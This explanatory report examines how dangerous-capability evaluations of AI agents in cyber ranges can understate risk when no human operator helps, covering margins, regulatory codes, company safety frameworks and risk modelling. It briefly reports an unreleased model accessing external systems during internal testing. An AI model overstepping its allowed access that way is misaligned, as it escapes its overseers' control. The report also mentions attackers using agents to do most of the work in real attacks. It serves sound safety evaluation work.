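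A developer might consider an agent dangerous if it could finish a certain cyber range half the time. If the agent finishes 3 of 10 runs, its score is 20 percentage points below that threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 7% to 65%, so chance alone could account for the whole gap. If it had finished 30 of 100 runs, the interval would be 21% to 40%. That would leave 10 points between the top of the interval and the threshold to allow for everything else, such as a better scaffold, a bigger budget or an operator's help.

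The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers companies that develop the most advanced models. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists what a margin should allow for. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have failed to get the model's best performance (under-elicitation), and attackers may get around the safeguards. The code also suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been.

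The size of a margin is probably best based on how accurate past evaluations were. A developer could record how far scores rose after its evaluators thought they had finished, and leave room for a rise of that size. Some rises have been large, as when Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78% after an outsider tried a different scaffold.

No such record exists for live human help. The pair-hacking trial covered only five challenges, and AutoPenBench's two agents differed in more than the help they received. Any adjustment to a score for an operator's help is therefore a guess for now, and evaluators should say so.

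Margins can also disappear quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, where GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A company that skips the full assessment for some new versions needs a margin wide enough to cover a jump that large.

### What the rules and frameworks require

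Companies that sign the EU code agree to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they are worried about. They also have to test the model with the kind of scaffold and tools that people are expected to use. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, most of which METR would call spurious failures.

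Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains the elicitation, justifies the margin and states when that justification would stop holding. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five is a very small sample for judging how easily someone could rescue failed runs. If one failed run in ten needed only a trivial fix, there would be a 59% chance that five randomly chosen failures included none of those runs.

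The code lists human-uplift studies as one way to evaluate a model. Its examples of elicitation cover computing power, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, further training and prompts, but not help from an operator during the run. Matching an attacker's abilities arguably includes that help, since many attackers will be working alongside the agent. But a company could work through every example without testing the effect of an operator's help.

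The European Commission calls the Code of Practice voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with the code. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, and results for five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons.

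Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes what the industry group's members do. It sorts assessments into three types, and an operator's help matters differently in each:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with one already judged safe. If evaluators underestimated what people could do with the old model, the new judgement inherits the mistake.
- A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can do a step that experts think holds attackers back. A failure is reassuring only if the attackers can't do that step themselves.
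- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of an attack with and without the model. This includes human help, but it measures uplift, not rescue.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds the margin into its alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model crosses an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may change the threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but readers should look for the evidence behind the change.

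Google DeepMind says its evaluators try to use appropriate scaffolding, computing power and "other augmentations", which may or may not include a human operator. It also accepts that other people may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, so its evaluations have to be conservative. It says this in a note about AI research, the one area where it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than it does, so the point applies more strongly to cyberattacks.

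Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. If a company acts whenever it can't rule out a capability, a model's failure on a test is useful only if the test is strong enough to rule that capability out. A test without a human operator is rarely that strong when real attackers would have one.

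Less than two weeks later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In a statement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, it said that pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of evaluation could not yet give decisive answers. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on published Risk Reports and provides for external review. A failed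 score is then one piece of evidence in a longer argument, and readers have to check that argument's assumptions about human help.

### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

Choosing a margin would be easier if someone could translate a score into the chance of a successful attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this with Cybench in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five Cybench tasks, from easiest to hardest. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder. They estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create and deploy malware successfully, assuming that the earlier stages of the attack had worked.

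Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for models available in early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that had mastered Cybench.

The second range is wide mainly because the two groups of experts disagreed. On a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the other group estimated 33%. They disagreed partly about the operator. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles, and that few people know how to use a model well.

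These estimates are based on very little evidence. Only five people's answers counted for the harder tasks, and they had 15 minutes per task. Some experts weren't sure whether the imagined model could solve the task reliably or only once, or whether it needed several attempts. Some also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had raised their estimates. The estimates also cover only one step of an attack.

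Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach to whole attacks in December 2025. In simplified form, their calculation is:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each necessary step. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year at a five-step attack. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.6^5, or about 7.8%, of the time. If each success causes $2 million of harm, the expected harm is about $15.6 million a year. If the real figure for each step is 70%, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time and the expected harm more than doubles, to about $33.6 million.

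Independent errors in different steps may partly cancel out, but under-elicitation from a weak scaffold or a missing operator can make every step look harder than it is. The models in the December paper assume that the benchmark results are accurate. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of under-elicitation would outweigh every other parameter if they included it.

Human experts needed up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, so the researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. They told it that the attacker's model would make errors that take "human troubleshooting time" and may go unnoticed, and that both make failure more likely. The instructions therefore treat human repair as a burden on the attacker, not as a way to rescue a failed run.

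That makes sense because the estimators had to judge how well an attacker would do with a model compared with the same attacker without one, and time spent fixing errors reduces the model's benefit. But someone starting from an agent's unaided score needs to adjust it upward, because an operator's repairs can only turn failures into successes. Every estimate assumes an operator, but the method doesn't measure the operator's contribution separately.

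The researchers tested their review process by changing three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario before showing it to an expert. The expert, who knew in advance that some figures might be false, objected to all three. This shows that he could spot badly wrong figures, but not that the originals were accurate. In their notes on all three original figures, the researchers warned that the source material was weak.

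*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. AI available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, and simulated experts provided estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models are more useful for finding the steps where better evidence would change the estimate most. The experts' dispute about operators suggests that human help is one of these steps.

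### Why a test can overstate the danger

A reader who adjusts a score only for missing human help may overestimate the risk, because many tests are easier than real attacks. No security team was watching the network in UK AISI's Zero Energy range, and a configuration error gave the agents a foothold. Hints can contain knowledge that an attacker would have to work to obtain. A public benchmark's tasks may also have been in a model's training data, which is one reason Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks with near-perfect scores.

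Testing without a human operator can understate the risk, and testing without defenders can overstate it, but these errors don't necessarily cancel out. For example, an operator might raise an agent's success rate from 30% to 50%, while real defenders would stop half of the attacks that succeed in the test. The success rate would then be 25%, slightly below the original score. But a skilled operator might also steer the agent away from actions that set off alarms, so that defenders stop fewer attacks. Testing the operator and the defenders separately would miss this effect.

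Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the broader objection that capability is only part of risk, which also depends on how often attackers use the capability and how much damage they do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, reaches more victims, needs less skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

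Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models were good at writing deceptive emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. A separate industry count of phishing fell sharply when a provider of free domain names shut down. They infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back, though they acknowledge that phishers may have been slow to adopt the models.

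By the same reasoning, an attacker might not bother with an agent that needs rescuing. Someone who already has a working method gains little from an agent that needs supervision, and may prefer an easier target. This argument has weakened since early 2025, because Anthropic has described a state-sponsored group, and later criminals and individuals, who used agents for most of the work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point out that attackers may build better scaffolds than the one a benchmark uses. Adoption and impact therefore affect how much a capability matters, but they don't make a low score more accurate.

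The two sides have worked together on the problem. Lukošiūtė and Swanda took part in the Cybench workshop, and Swanda also co-wrote the study of nine kinds of attack.

### Reading one evaluation check by check

AgentCyberRange, from June 2026, gives enough detail to show how a reader might combine these checks. On the network tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7% of targets in an average run and on 43.9% in at least one of three runs.

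Liu and colleagues found that agents searched poorly and often missed information they needed. Someone who knew where to look could easily have fixed some of these failures. The grading can also miss valid alternative routes, so some recorded failures may have been successes.

If every target had been equally hard and the runs independent, a 31.7% success rate would have produced at least one success in three runs on about 68% of targets. The actual figure was 43.9%, so the agent seems to have kept failing on the same targets. A few more identical retries would probably add few successes.

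The agent ran in Codex, a good commercial scaffold, so the software is unlikely to be the main reason it failed. The two-hour limit on each run is a more likely cause. Attacks inside a network took 85 minutes on average, so the limit may have cut some runs short.

No human intervened during the runs. Hints about specific weaknesses raised the success rate over three runs to 68.3%, but how much a live operator would have helped is unknown.

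Liu and colleagues were building a benchmark, not deciding whether to release a model, so readers have to choose their own limit. If the limit were 50% of targets within three runs, the unaided score would be 6 points below it and the score with detailed hints 18 points above it.

By that standard, the evaluation can't support a claim that GPT-5.5 was safe in the hands of an attacker who already knew the network's weaknesses. The claim is better supported for a novice who knew only the entry point, but a 6-point margin is too small to allow for a longer time limit, the grading errors and live help. Readers also can't treat 43.9% as the chance of breaking into a real company, because the defences in these ranges were simulated at best. The result doesn't apply to the stronger models released since.

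### Whether better agents make rescue less important

If an agent always succeeds, an operator has nothing to rescue. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both completed Zero Energy in every run that wasn't cut short. But rescue doesn't become steadily less important as agents improve. The table uses the imaginary 32-step task again, where any error ends the run unless an operator repairs it.

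| Success rate at each step | Agent alone | With one repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 16% | 12 points |
| 95% | 19% | 52% | 33 points |
| 97% | 38% | 75% | 37 points |
| 99% | 72% | 96% | 23 points |
| 99.9% | 97% | 100% | 3 points |

A weak agent makes too many errors for one repair to save most runs, and a very strong one rarely needs a repair, so the operator makes the most difference for agents in between. Raising an agent's success rate at each step from 90% to 97% makes it better on its own and also triples the value of a single repair.

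The problem returns on harder tasks. On a task with 100 steps, the agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of runs alone, but 74% with one repair. The gain is back to 37 points, after falling to 23 on the shorter task. A safety case based on failures at the hardest available tasks is therefore likely to involve agents close enough to success for human help to matter.

The calculation assumes that somebody can make the repair, which becomes less likely as targets get harder. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models, did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. When a run like that fails because the agent lacks a new idea, few people could supply one, so the agent's unaided score may be close to the most a novice could achieve with it. An expert team might still get past the obstacle, so evaluators who want to rule out that threat need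 to test the agent with help from people of comparable skill.
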